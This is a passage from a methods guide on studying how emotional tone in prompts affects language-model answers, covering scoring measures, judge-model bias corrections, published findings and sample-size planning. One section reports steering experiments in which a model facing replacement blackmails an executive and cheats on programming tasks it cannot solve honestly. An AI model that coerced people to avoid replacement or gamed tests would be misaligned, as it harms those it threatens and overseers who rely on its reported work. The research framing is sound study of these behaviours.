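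Researchers who study political opinion online similarly distinguish sentiment from stance, the position a text takes on something. *Stance Detection* (2023) gives the example "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!", which has a positive sentiment but a negative stance towards Trump. According to *Cross-Target Stance Detection* (2024), researchers sometimes conflate the two.

Experiments on prompt tone can also mistake an answer's position for its emotional tone. For *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly — Until It Doesn't*, Bardol (2025) wrote 52 questions in three versions each. For example, Bardol asked whether coffee improves concentration, and reworded the question to present this as obvious in one version and dubious in another. GPT-4 answered each version once, then rated whether its answer took an affirmative, negative or neutral position. Bardol reports these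 ratings as emotional tone, so a calm explanation that AI can't replace teachers counts as negative.

GPT-4 rated half of its answers to the "obvious" versions as positive, compared with 15 percent of its answers to the neutral versions. The wording clearly had an effect, but the "obvious" versions also suggested an answer, so the model may have agreed with the user more often. GPT-4 also gave its ratings with the question still in view, so the ratings were not blind to the version.

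### What each measure can detect

| Measure | What it detects | What it misses or confuses |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts and sentiment scores | Tone | The conclusion, and whether the model borrowed the words from the passage |
| Distance between embeddings | Any overall difference in wording or subject | What the difference is |
| Rubric items | Particular content, such as risks named or alternatives considered | Anything not on the list, and how much weight each point carries |
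| Pairwise comparison | Small differences in the conclusion | How pessimistic either answer is in absolute terms |
| Human coding | Whatever the coders have learned to look for | Little in principle, but it is slow, and coders tire |

Word counts take little compute and give the same result every time. They are more useful if they exclude words that also appear in the passage, but a model can still pick up a gloomy style from the passage without repeating any of its words.

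An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. The usual measure of how alike two embeddings *a* and *b* are is

similarity = (*a* · *b*)/(|*a*| × |*b*|)

where the dot means the same as in the formula for valence readings, and |*a*| is the length of *a* as a vector. If assessments written after gloomy stories resemble each other more than they resemble those written after cheerful ones, something has changed. The cause might be a different judgement, or just more mentions of a failed concert. "Will open on time" and "won't open on time" can also have similar embeddings despite their opposite conclusions.

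Embeddings may also be a poor basis for predicting human scores. In *More power to you*, Mozer and Miratrix (2023) trained software to predict the grades people gave to school essays. Embeddings did worse than a set of more than 300 simpler features, including word counts, sentence structure and emotional vocabulary.

A rubric is a fixed list of questions about each answer. For the library, the questions might be how many risks and strengths the assessment mentions, as in the coding of traces, and whether it considers an alternative such as opening one floor first. These questions suit a study of reasoning better than general marks for quality, because two assessments could get the same marks and reach opposite conclusions. *Emotional Framing as a Control Channel*, which compares neutral, supportive and threatening prompts, scores answers on seven general qualities: accuracy, relevance, coherence,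 depth, linguistic quality, instruction sensitivity and creativity.

In a pairwise comparison, the scorer reads one assessment from each condition and decides which is more pessimistic about the completion date. This can reveal differences too small to change a yes-or-no verdict. But it also puts gloomy and cheerful wording side by side, so a scorer sensitive to tone may pick the gloomier text regardless of its conclusion about the date.

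Human coding is the standard for checking the other measures, though tone can sway people too. Two coders should work independently, without knowing the condition, and the experimenter should report how often they agree in each condition. Low agreement only after gloomy passages would suggest that the wording of those answers makes their assessments harder to interpret.

Experimenters should choose one primary measure before collecting any answers. With ten independent measures and no real effect, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5 percent level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. For the library, a good primary measure is the share of assessments that conclude the work will probably finish late. Experimenters should also decide in advance how to code assessments with no clear conclusion, for example as "not late". Tone and the number of risks can be secondary measures.

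### Using a judge model

People can't easily read thousands of assessments, so most experimenters use a judge model, a language model that scores the answers. A reasonable procedure has six steps:

1. Give the judge the assessment and the coding question, but not the passage, the condition or the final forecast.
2. Mask phrases that echo the passage.
3. Shuffle the assessments from all conditions.
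4. Use a judge from a different model family than the tested model.
5. Score each assessment in a new conversation.
6. Compare the judge's codes with human codes in every condition.

The experimenter has to remove the forecast before the judge sees the assessment, because the judge could otherwise read "35 percent", code the assessment as "late" and ignore the text. After the coding, the experimenter can compare the codes with the forecasts and read any assessment where the two don't match.

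Masking an assessment requires finding its references to the passage. A program can find runs of words that the two share, but someone also has to look for paraphrases such as "like that unlucky concert". Replacing each reference with the same neutral marker hides the story, but the markers may reveal the condition if they appear mostly after gloomy stories. Deleting a reference can also change the conclusion if the reference is part of the argument. Scoring a sample with and without masking shows how much masking changes the scores.

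Judges can be very sensitive to tone. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) introduced a test in which one of two answers is rewritten in an emotional style. In one example, the false claim that 3.11 is greater than 3.8 "ruthlessly reveals the cruelty of reality". *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) ran the test on eight decision models, which, like Jev, return a probability for each option instead of text. Each model compared two answers to a mathematics or science question, one written to be clearer than the other. A typical decision model preferred the clearer answer 99 percent of the time, but only 42 percent of the time when that answer had a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone.

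Language-model judges from 2026 were less biased overall. Swapping the order of the two answers hardly changed their verdicts, but it did change those of all eight decision models. Anyone who uses pairwise comparison should still run both orders. Decision models cost much less, but one from a different company may still belong to the same family as the model it judges. Five of the eight began as Qwen models, so they would be a poor choice for judging Qwen's answers.

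Lukassen and colleagues' method also works as a test of a judge before the main experiment. The experimenter takes some assessments, has each rewritten in a cheerful and a gloomy tone with the same conclusion, and calculates

excess = share of verdicts that change after a rewrite − share that change when the judge scores the same text again

If 12 percent of verdicts change after a rewrite and 3 percent change on a repeat, the excess is nine percentage points. Lukassen and colleagues call this a bias only when the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the excess is above five points. As with rewritten passages, someone has to check for side effects, such as a less certain conclusion.

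Separate conversations matter because earlier scores can anchor later ones. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models grade 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an earlier score, which the researchers had picked at random from values below 4. Average grades fell clearly in seven of the eight models, by up to 0.71 points.

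Instructions didn't stop earlier scores from affecting the grade in a follow-up with GPT-4.1 and one text. When the prompt included an earlier score, the grade fell by 0.43 points with the ordinary prompt, 0.46 with a warning to ignore earlier scores and 0.63 with a request for step-by-step analysis. The warning did help in a separate task that used categories instead of grades. The prompt with the earlier score also gave an attempt number, so the score may not explain the whole drop. Leaving earlier scores out is easier than trying to counteract them.

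The coding question needs its own test. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, recommends refining the judge's prompt on one set of human-coded texts and then measuring its accuracy on another. The second set is needed because the prompt may fit quirks of the first. Both sets should include assessments from every condition. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce judges' biases, warns that such corrections may not protect groups missing from the human-labelled data. A judge checked only on assessments written after neutral passages could still misread gloomy assessments.

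### Correcting for the judge's errors

Two numbers describe the accuracy of a judge that sorts assessments into "late" and "not late". Sensitivity is the share of truly "late" assessments that it codes as late, and specificity is the share of the others that it codes as not late. Here "truly" means according to the human coders. The judge's observed rate is

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

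and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapted it for language models used as judges.

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90, and codes 40 percent of assessments as late after gloomy stories and 31 percent after cheerful ones. The corrected rates are

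(0.40 + 0.90 − 1)/(0.85 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.30/0.75 = 40 percent

(0.31 + 0.90 − 1)/(0.85 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.21/0.75 = 28 percent

The rate after gloomy stories doesn't change because the judge's errors cancel. Of every 100 assessments, it misses six of the 40 that are truly late and wrongly codes six of the other 60 as late. After cheerful stories, it misses about four and wrongly adds about seven, which raises that rate by about three points. The valence effect is therefore 12 points, though the judge's raw codes show only nine.

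In that example, the judge is equally accurate in both conditions, so its errors only shrink the effect. Errors that depend on the condition can create an apparent effect where none exists. Suppose 30 percent of assessments are truly late after either story, but gloomy wording misleads the judge. Its sensitivity is 0.85 after both kinds of story, but its specificity is 0.80 after gloomy stories and 0.90 after cheerful ones.

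| | After gloomy story | After cheerful story | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Judge's observed rate | 39.5% | 32.5% | 7 points |
| Corrected with the average specificity, 0.85 | 35% | 25% | 10 points |
| Corrected with each condition's own specificity | 30% | 30% | 0 |

The judge's scores show a false effect of seven points, and a correction that ignores the difference between conditions increases it to ten. As Fiedler (2026) explains in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, the correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's *J*. With the average specificity, *J* is 0.70, and 7/0.70 is 10. A worse judge has a smaller *J*, so the correction magnifies any mismatch more.

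Fiedler found a severe case when comparing two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened the gap to 33 points. With separate error rates for each model, the estimated difference was close to zero, but the 95 percent interval ran from −64 to +53 points. The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (*J* was 0.09), a problem that no correction formula can fix.

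The correction also adds uncertainty, because the experimenter must estimate sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of human labels. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 codes 30 percent of answers as correct. Even with unlimited machine scores, a 95 percent interval narrower than ten percentage points requires about 200 human labels. Measuring a valence effect requires estimating two such corrected rates.

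Sometimes it is better to use the human labels alone. Under Lee and colleagues' formula, the correction improves on those labels only if a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity is right more than 85 percent of the time. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between pairs of answers, and none was good enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

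### Combining human and machine labels

Prediction-powered inference uses human labels to correct the judge's average, without estimating its sensitivity and specificity. People code a random sample of assessments from each condition, and the judge scores all of them. For each condition,

estimate = judge's average on the other assessments + average of (human code − judge's code) in the sample

In the false-effect example, the judge's rate after gloomy stories is 39.5 percent and people find 30 percent, so the correction is −9.5 points. The correction after cheerful stories is −2.5 points. Both corrected rates are 30 percent, so the false effect disappears. If the experimenter pooled the samples and subtracted the average correction of six points from both rates, the seven-point effect would remain. Mozer and Miratrix, who use a similar method for randomised trials in education, also calculate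 the correction separately for each group.

A later version adds a setting, λ, that controls how much the judge counts:

estimate = human average in the sample + λ × (judge's average on the other assessments − judge's average in the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the basic method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. Software chooses the value that gives the most precise result, so a poor judge does little harm.

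Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that with large samples, even the basic version is more precise than the correction based on sensitivity and specificity. Their formulas make it possible to compare the methods for the earlier example, where the true rates were 40 and 28 percent. Suppose people code 200 assessments in each condition and the judge alone scores another 1,000, with all assessments independent:

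| Method | 95% interval for the 12-point effect |
|---|---|
| Human codes only | ±9 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity, estimated in each condition | ±10 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, basic | ±8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | ±7 points |

The judge's 2,000 extra scores narrow the interval by about two points at most. They would help more if the judge were more accurate or the human sample were smaller.

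Prediction-powered inference assumes that the human-coded assessments are a random sample of those in the experiment. Lee and colleagues showed that it can be biased if the labels come from elsewhere and the true rate there is different. The older correction still works when the true rate is different, but it assumes that the judge's error rates are the same in the labeled data and the experiment. In a valence experiment, it is easy to draw the human-coded sample from the experiment's own answers, so prediction-powered inference is usually the better choice.

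Design-based supervised learning is more flexible, because assessments can have different chances of going to a human coder as long as the experimenter knows those chances. The experimenter might send people more of the assessments in which a gloomy tone accompanies an optimistic conclusion, since the judge is most likely to misread those. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, describe three steps:

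1. A statistical model learns to predict the human code from the judge's code and other features, such as length and sentiment. It makes each prediction, *g*, without having trained on that assessment.
2. Each assessment gets an adjusted score. If nobody coded it, the score is *g*. If a person gave it the code *Y*, the score is *g* + (*Y* − *g*)/π, where π is the chance that it would go to a coder.
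3. The experimenter analyses the adjusted scores as if they were ordinary outcomes.

Suppose the prediction is 0.3 and one assessment in five goes to a coder. An uncoded assessment scores 0.3. If a coder finds that its conclusion is "late" (*Y* = 1), it scores 0.3 + 0.7/0.2 = 3.8, and if not, it scores 0.3 − 0.3/0.2 = −1.2. These scores make no sense for a single assessment, but each coded assessment also represents four uncoded ones, so the averages are right even when the predictions are poor.

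Even highly accurate machine labels can need the correction. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, the labels were right 90 percent of the time, but 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from them without correction contained the true value only 40 percent of the time.

Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, compared the two newer methods on four collections of text. Design-based supervised learning usually came closer to the results of full expert coding, but on one collection it did worse than a small set of expert labels used alone, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Both methods became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels. That threshold comes from regressions with five unknowns, so a simple comparison of two averages may need fewer. Experimenters can use the simpler prediction-powered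 method when they only want the valence effect, and design-based supervised learning when they sample unequally or analyze several factors.

To judge a corrected result, readers need to know how the correction worked. Fiedler recommends stating whether the results are raw or corrected, how many human labels there were, and whether the compared groups shared those labels. He also recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and *J* with confidence intervals, along with the difference in *J* between groups, which in a valence experiment are the conditions. If *J* is 0.75 after cheerful stories and 0.40 after gloomy ones, the experimenter should make a weaker claim, even if the corrected effect is large.

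## What studies of emotional context have found

The designer of a valence experiment needs a rough estimate of the effect size, because a design that can detect a 20-point shift may miss a one-point shift. Published results range from no measurable difference to a model that stops gambling altogether. Much of that variation comes from differences in what the researchers measured and how they introduced the emotion.

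### EmotionPrompt and NegativePrompt

The idea that emotional wording improves a model's answers became popular in 2023 with a technique called EmotionPrompt. In *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) wrote 11 short texts, such as "This is very important to my career", and added each to the end of ordinary task instructions. They tested six models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, on 24 fairly simple tasks from the Instruction Induction collection and 21 harder ones from BIG-Bench. They reported relative improvements of 8 percent on the Instruction Induction tasks and 115 percent on the BIG-Bench tasks.

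*NegativePrompt* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) then tested five models on the same 45 tasks with ten discouraging texts, which used phrases such as "beyond your skill". It reported improvements of 13 and 46 percent. If encouragement and discouragement both help, valence can't explain the benefit.

The reported improvements also depend on picking winners. Both papers give an average over all the added texts and a higher score that counts only the best one. These are the scores with instructions written by people and no worked examples (on BIG-Bench, 0 is random guessing and 100 is a human expert):

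| Study and tasks | No added text | Average of all texts | Best text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmotionPrompt, Instruction Induction | 51.65 | 51.98 | 55.24 |
| EmotionPrompt, BIG-Bench | 10.16 | 10.61 | 11.92 |
| NegativePrompt, Instruction Induction | 56.08 | 54.37 | 62.03 |
| NegativePrompt, BIG-Bench | 14.31 | 14.96 | 18.37 |

The reported percentages match the last column. The 115 percent is the average of two relative gains, 17 percent with the human instructions above and 213 percent with program-generated instructions. The second gain is so large in percentage terms because the score started very low, rising from 2.39 to 7.47.

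Chance alone makes the best of several texts look effective. If 11 texts had no effect and their scores varied randomly with a standard deviation of two points, the best score would average 3.2 points above the mean. For EmotionPrompt on Instruction Induction, the gap between the best text and the average was 3.3 points. Some texts may still suit some tasks, but showing this would require choosing the best text on one set of questions and testing it on another.

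Some gains appear even without selecting among the emotional texts. With five worked examples in the prompt, the average score across all ten NegativePrompt texts was 64.15, compared with 59.47 without any of these texts. But neither study tested a neutral text of similar length, so the gain might come from adding any sentence.

Some EmotionPrompt texts contain instructions as well as emotional content. The one that did best on BIG-Bench mentions the user's career, but it also asks for a confidence score and the main reasons for the answer. Asking for reasons may improve a model's performance whatever the tone of the prompt.

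In a separate test, 106 people rated pairs of GPT-4 answers to 30 questions and scored the EmotionPrompt answers 10.9 percent higher on average. Each prompt produced only one answer per question, so having many raters made the scores for those 30 pairs precise but couldn't show how much the results would have differed with another set of answers.

*The Good, The Bad, and Why* (2023), by contrast, presented unpleasant sentences such as "Your friend Bob is sick" as an attack that lowers language models' performance.

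### Experiments on "anxiety"

In *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias*, Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues (2023) tested how anxious and neutral passages affected models' answers to a 21-item anxiety questionnaire, with statements such as "I feel agonized over my problems". GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the passages. For the anxious ones, they described in about 100 words something that made them feel anxious. For the neutral ones, they stated a fact they knew, such as the history of the chocolate chip cookie. Six of the 12 models tested answered consistently when the researchers reworded the items and reordered the options. All six gave more anxious answers after the anxious passages than after the neutral ones.

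The researchers then measured social bias with 150 questions, 30 in each of five categories. In one, a grandfather and grandson try to book a taxi through an app, and the question is who was uncomfortable using the phone. The text doesn't include this information, so the unbiased answer is that nobody can tell. The researchers also added 30 anxious passages of varying strength, bringing the total to 40.

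Neutral passages increased bias about as much as anxious ones. Compared with no passage, and after adjusting for questionnaire scores, anxious passages multiplied the odds of a biased answer by about 1.9 and neutral ones by about 2.0, a difference that was not statistically significant. Without the neutral passages, the researchers could easily have concluded that anxiety nearly doubled the odds.

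Biased answers were also linked to anxiety itself, though more weakly. In four of the six models, passages that produced higher questionnaire scores also tended to produce more biased answers. But the passages weren't matched, so those that produced higher scores may have differed in other ways. Another problem, which Coda-Forno and colleagues acknowledge, is that a model that has just stated a fact in a neutral passage may be less likely to answer that it can't tell.

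Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, gave GPT-4 accounts of traumatic events followed by a 20-item anxiety questionnaire, scored from 20 to 80. The average score rose from about 31 to 68, then fell to 44 when relaxation exercises followed the accounts. These shifts are large, but they are in the model's description of its own state. When the University of Zurich announced the study, it listed the effect on performance as an open question. A designer can use the questionnaire as a rough manipulation check, though a model may give anxious answers simply because they fit the preceding text.

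### Accuracy in larger experiments

The best evidence on accuracy comes from Joshi, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Sticks and Stones*. They set out four hypotheses in advance and ran 28,000 trials with five frontier models from 2026 on four reasoning benchmarks. Of these trials, 12,000 used positive wording, 12,000 negative and 4,000 neutral, and the emotional wording came in three intensities. Each model answered the same questions in every condition. Two theories made opposite predictions, one that praise might make models too agreeable to reason well and the other that threats might disrupt their reasoning.

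Neither prediction held. Accuracy after positive and negative wording differed by 0.04 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.34 to 0.42. The interval rules out a difference of more than about half a point on these tasks. Earlier studies had reported differences of two to five points.

The narrow interval makes it unlikely that the near-zero average hides large effects that cancel out, with threats helping on some questions and hurting on others. If the 12,000 pairs of positive and negative trials were independent, an interval of that width implies that only four or five pairs in 100 had one right answer and one wrong answer. Some of those pairs would have differed even if the tone had stayed the same.

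With either tone, the model scored 1.3 to 1.4 points below its baseline of 88.9 percent with neutral wording. Chance would produce a gap that large about 2 percent of the time, or 6 percent after a correction for testing several hypotheses, so the evidence is only suggestive. After seeing this result, the researchers added a control with irrelevant, unemotional text. The results were consistent with the idea that any irrelevant material distracts the model a little, but a new experiment needs to confirm this because the control was not planned in advance. *Emotional Framing as a Control Channel*, which scored the quality of answers with a rubric, also found that neutral prompts were generally the most reliable.

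Joshi and colleagues criticise EmotionPrompt for estimating its effects from only 13 to 20 items. With 20 questions, one changed answer moves accuracy by five percentage points, more than three times the possible distraction effect. Their own study used 200 to 1,319 questions for each combination of conditions.

*Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested individual emotions instead of broad tones. GPT-4o wrote sentences of five to eight words expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise, such as "I feel like crying over this mess." Three models answered questions from six benchmarks, with one of these sentences placed before each question. Most changes in accuracy were close to zero, particularly in arithmetic and medicine.

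The changes were larger and less consistent on SocialIQA, a benchmark about everyday social situations, where the same emotion could help one model and hurt another. Zhao and colleagues suggest that emotional text matters more when the task already involves people's feelings and intentions. Another possibility is that the model treats the emotional sentence as part of the situation. "I feel utterly heartbroken over this situation" is irrelevant to an arithmetic problem, but it could look like evidence in a question about a quarrel between friends.

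Stronger wording made little difference. On medical questions, "I am extremely sad" had about the same effect as "I am sad". Sentences written by four graduate students gave similar results to those written by GPT-4o, but that comparison used one model and only 219 questions, too few to detect a difference of a point or two.

A side experiment on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is especially useful for designers. It compared adding an emotional sentence with paraphrasing the problem itself. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the original problem:

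| Model | Accuracy on original | Sentence added (happy / sad) | Problem paraphrased (happy / sad) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 94.97% | +0.15 / +0.45 | −1.50 / −2.85 |
| GPT-OSS | 94.67% | +0.23 / −0.90 | −2.70 / −3.68 |
| Llama 3.3 | 95.00% | +0.12 / −0.18 | −1.68 / −3.18 |
| Qwen3 | 93.93% | +0.22 / +0.21 | −1.28 / −2.64 |

Paraphrasing lowered accuracy in every case. The largest drops, of 6.6 to 7.8 points, came with surprise, which is neither clearly pleasant nor clearly unpleasant. Accuracy was about 1.3 points lower on average with sad paraphrases than with happy ones. This may be a valence effect, but a paraphrase can also make a problem harder to follow, and there was no such consistent gap with the added sentences.

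Zhao and colleagues compared emotional sentences with a baseline that had no added sentence, so even the small effects they found might come from adding any sentence, rather than from its emotion. They also trained a small program to choose the emotion most likely to help with each question. Its choices did at least as well as the average fixed emotion on five benchmarks, but choosing among six neutral sentences might have worked equally well.

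### Judgements and choices

Accuracy may be the outcome least likely to change with a prompt's tone, since a mathematics problem has the same answer whatever the tone. Judgements are more open to influence. In Zheng's investment experiment, pleasant and unpleasant images changed how often models bought a risky stock. The study of endorsement described earlier, which used distressed messages from users, also found a clear shift.

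Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, compared two ways of introducing an emotion into a series of decision tasks, mainly with Qwen3-4B, a small open reasoning model. In the first, the prompt told the model to pretend to feel something. In the second, the researchers left the prompt alone and changed the model's activations, the internal numbers that an experimenter can also use to check passages:

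new activation = old activation + *β* × emotion direction

The emotion direction is a list of numbers, scaled to a length of 1, that distinguishes emotional texts from neutral ones. The setting *β* controls the strength of the push.

One task offered a certain sum or a gamble, such as $5 for certain or a 10 percent chance of $100. That gamble is worth $10 on average, an advantage of $5. The researchers described the model's choices with the formula

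p(gamble) = 1/(1 + exp(−(*τ* × advantage + *b*)))

where *τ* is the model's sensitivity to the advantage and *b* is its general willingness to gamble. Suppose *τ* is 1 and *b* is 0. The model gambles 99 percent of the time when the advantage is $5 and 88 percent of the time when it is $2. If fear lowers *b* to −3, the figures become 88 and 27 percent. The model is more cautious, but it still takes a gamble that is good enough.

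Injecting fear into the activations had roughly this kind of graded effect. When told to feel fear, the model almost never gambled, however good the odds, and when told to feel anger, it gambled more, even when the gamble was worth less than the certain sum.

Such extreme shifts make an effect hard to study, even though they make it easy to detect. Another task used gambles with equal chances of a gain and a loss to estimate how much more heavily the model weighed losses than gains. When told to feel fear, the model rejected every gamble, which made the estimate impossible. Milder wording didn't reliably help, but raising *β* shifted the model's valuation of gains gradually.

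The two methods can also have opposite effects. People usually prefer a gamble with known odds to one with unknown odds, and sadness has been found to weaken this preference. Injecting sadness into the model weakened it too, but instructing the model to feel sad strengthened it slightly. Neither method reliably changed how far the model relied on stereotypes when judging someone's conduct. Coda-Forno and colleagues had linked anxiety to bias, but they studied a different emotion, task and set of models.

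### Thinking about emotion and emotional thinking

The reasoning traces suggest why the methods differ. Tak and colleagues call what follows an instruction "thinking about emotion" and what follows an injection "emotional thinking".

A larger Qwen model was asked to choose between $100 today and $105 tomorrow. When the prompt specified no emotion, the model discussed interest rates and answered that it was indifferent. When told to feel fear, it wrote that the user wanted it to "pretend to be a human experiencing fear", reasoned that frightened people want security, and took the $100. This trace was calm in tone and used fear as one of its premises.

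With fear injected, the model also took the $100, but this time its trace included "I'm shaking", and it repeated the instructions and lost track of whether the question asked for the better or the worse option. This shows that a strong injection can damage the model's reasoning in general, so an apparent effect of fear could be an effect of confusion.

A gloomy context passage resembles neither method closely. An instruction to feel fear gives the model a role, which it can play by applying what it knows about frightened people. A story about a failed concert assigns no role, and nothing in the prompt indicates whether the user wants the model to treat the story as evidence, ignore it or pick up its tone. The large effects of instructions are therefore a poor guide to the effects of passages. Tak and colleagues suggest testing less conspicuous emotional material, because emotions tend to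 affect people's judgements more when the source isn't obvious.

### Changing emotion representations directly

In Anthropic's study of emotion concepts, Sofroniew and colleagues measured how Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotions, and also strengthened and weakened those representations. In one test, the model was an email assistant that was about to be replaced and had discovered an executive's affair. Strengthening the "desperate" representation made the model more likely to blackmail the executive, and strengthening "calm" made it less likely. The two changes had the same effects on cheating in programming tasks that the model couldn't complete honestly.

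Strengthening a model's representation of "desperate" sometimes increased cheating while the written reasoning stayed composed. A representation of emotion can therefore affect behaviour without emotional language appearing in the reasoning.

Strengthening some positive emotions made Claude more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with or flatter the user. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026) found that ordinary prompts had a similar effect in one model, where positive prompts increased sycophancy and negative ones hardly changed it. A passage could therefore affect how readily a model agrees with a plan's supporters without affecting its accuracy.

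An independent test, *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state*, reports a similar pattern in one model and one scenario. The blackmail rate was 67 percent at baseline, 13 percent after a push towards "calm" and 80 percent after a push towards "desperate". The push towards calm had a much larger effect even in log-odds (−2.6 against +0.7), so the limited room above 67 percent doesn't explain the asymmetry. At twice the strength, calm eliminated blackmail and most answers stayed coherent, while random pushes of the same size wrecked the model's output. This control is important because incoherent output would also lower the blackmail rate.

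The test also found a direction in the activations that the author could read reliably, but steering the activations along it barely changed the model's blackmail behavior. A passage may therefore change a readable signal of valence without that signal influencing the answer.

These experiments show that representations of emotion can affect behaviour, but they are weak evidence about the effect of valence alone. Desperation is both more unpleasant and more agitated than calm, so arousal could explain the results. Researchers can also change activations more than a 150-word story would.

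### Guessing the size of an effect

Comparing the main results gives a designer a rough range:

| Emotional material | Outcome | Size of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative wording (Joshi and colleagues) | Accuracy | 0.04 points |
| Happy or sad sentence (Zhao and colleagues) | Accuracy in mathematics | 0.01 to 1.13 points |
| Irrelevant images, with recall (Zheng) | Choice of stock, GPT-5.4 models | 3 points from one end of the scale to the other |
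| The same images (Zheng) | Choice of stock, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models | 24 points from one end to the other |
| Instruction to feel fear (Tak and colleagues) | Choice of gamble | Gambling almost stops |

Effects are larger for choices than for accuracy, and larger still when the prompt tells the model what to feel. However, the accuracy and choice figures come from different studies, which used different emotional material. For example, Zheng's models had to describe memories that the images evoked, while Joshi and colleagues' models didn't. An experimenter could separate the effect of the outcome measured from that of the material by putting the same choir stories before a mathematics problem, the library forecast and the question about the opening ceremony.

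Newer models seem less sensitive to emotional context, but comparing early studies with recent ones is weak evidence for this because the early studies had fewer items, selected their best results and lacked neutral text. Their models also had more room to improve, averaging near 50 percent on Instruction Induction, compared with about 89 percent in the *Sticks and Stones* baseline. Zheng's comparison is more convincing because every model did the same task, though the newer models may also reason better.

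Reasoning doesn't always make a model less sensitive to emotional material. Tak and colleagues found that reasoning made choices more consistent with rational rules but also made the model more responsive to induced emotions. The two findings may be compatible, because a reasoning model can recognize that an image is irrelevant and ignore it, but when the prompt tells it to feel afraid, reasoning also helps it work out what a frightened person would do.

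For the library experiment, a sensible first guess is that a matched pair of choir stories will have no visible effect on the inspector problem, which has a correct answer. In a current reasoning model, the pair will probably move the open forecast by a few points at most. If the forecast moves by ten points or more, the experimenter should first reread the stories for advice or evidence about building work.

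## Deciding the sample size and analysing the results

If a pair of choir stories moves the library forecast by only a few points, the experiment has to be precise enough to detect that shift. The easiest way to gain precision is to send the cheerful and gloomy prompts many times each. But even a thousand repeats of one pair of stories before one plan can't support a general claim about tone, because they give no evidence about other stories or plans.

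Psychologists made this mistake with words and pictures. In 1973 Herbert Clark pointed out that researchers who compared two kinds of word often tested many people on a few words of each kind, then analysed the results as if those words were the whole language. A few unusual words could produce a difference, and adding participants would only make that difference look more certain. In 2012 Charles Judd, Jacob Westfall and David Kenny showed that social psychologists were doing the same with stimuli such as photographs. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar "fixed-effect fallacy" in studies that treat a single answer as typical of a prompt.

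*Establishing best practices in large language model research* describes a study that treated repeated answers to the same prompts as independent. Accounting for the correlation between repeats cut the effective sample size more than a hundredfold, and a highly significant result was no longer significant. The study needed more abstracts, its test material, rather than more repeats.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

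Suppose the experimenter puts *P* mirrored pairs before each of *Q* questions, such as forecasts for the library, bridge and playground plans, and collects *R* repeats per condition. That takes 2*PQR* calls to the model. The variance of the average valence effect is

variance = s_p²/*P* + s_q²/*Q* + s_pq²/(*PQ*) + 2s_e²/(*PQR*)

and its square root is the standard error, a measure of how far the estimate typically falls from the true average. Each *s* is a standard deviation:

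| Symbol | What it measures | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| s_p | How much the valence effect differs between mirrored pairs | 4 points |
| s_q | How much the valence effect differs between questions | 3 points |
| s_pq | How much particular combinations of pair and question depart from the pattern, for example because one story happens to suit one plan | 5 points |
| s_e | How much repeats of exactly the same prompt differ | 10 points |

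The last term has a 2 because the valence effect is the difference between two averages, each with its own random variation.

The formula doesn't include differences in the plans' prospects, because these cancel when every plan appears after each story. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows how much this kind of pairing can reduce the difference needed for significance when comparing two models on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems. If both models solve about half the problems, they must differ by about 11 percentage points in an unpaired analysis. Comparing them problem by problem lowers this to 8 points, and averaging over repeats as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

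With one pair, one question and 1,000 repeats, the variance is 16 + 9 + 25 + 0.2 = 50.2, so the standard error is 7.1 points. Analysing the repeats alone would include only the last term and give a standard error of 0.45. The result would then be significant about nine times in ten even if tone had no effect on average, because almost any particular story and plan will differ a little from the average.

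Spreading the same 2,000 calls over 40 pairs and 25 questions, with each prompt run once, gives a variance of 0.4 + 0.36 + 0.025 + 0.2 = 0.985 and a standard error of 0.99. The thousand repeats of one combination give about the same variance as five combinations answered once each, if each of the five uses a different pair and a different question.

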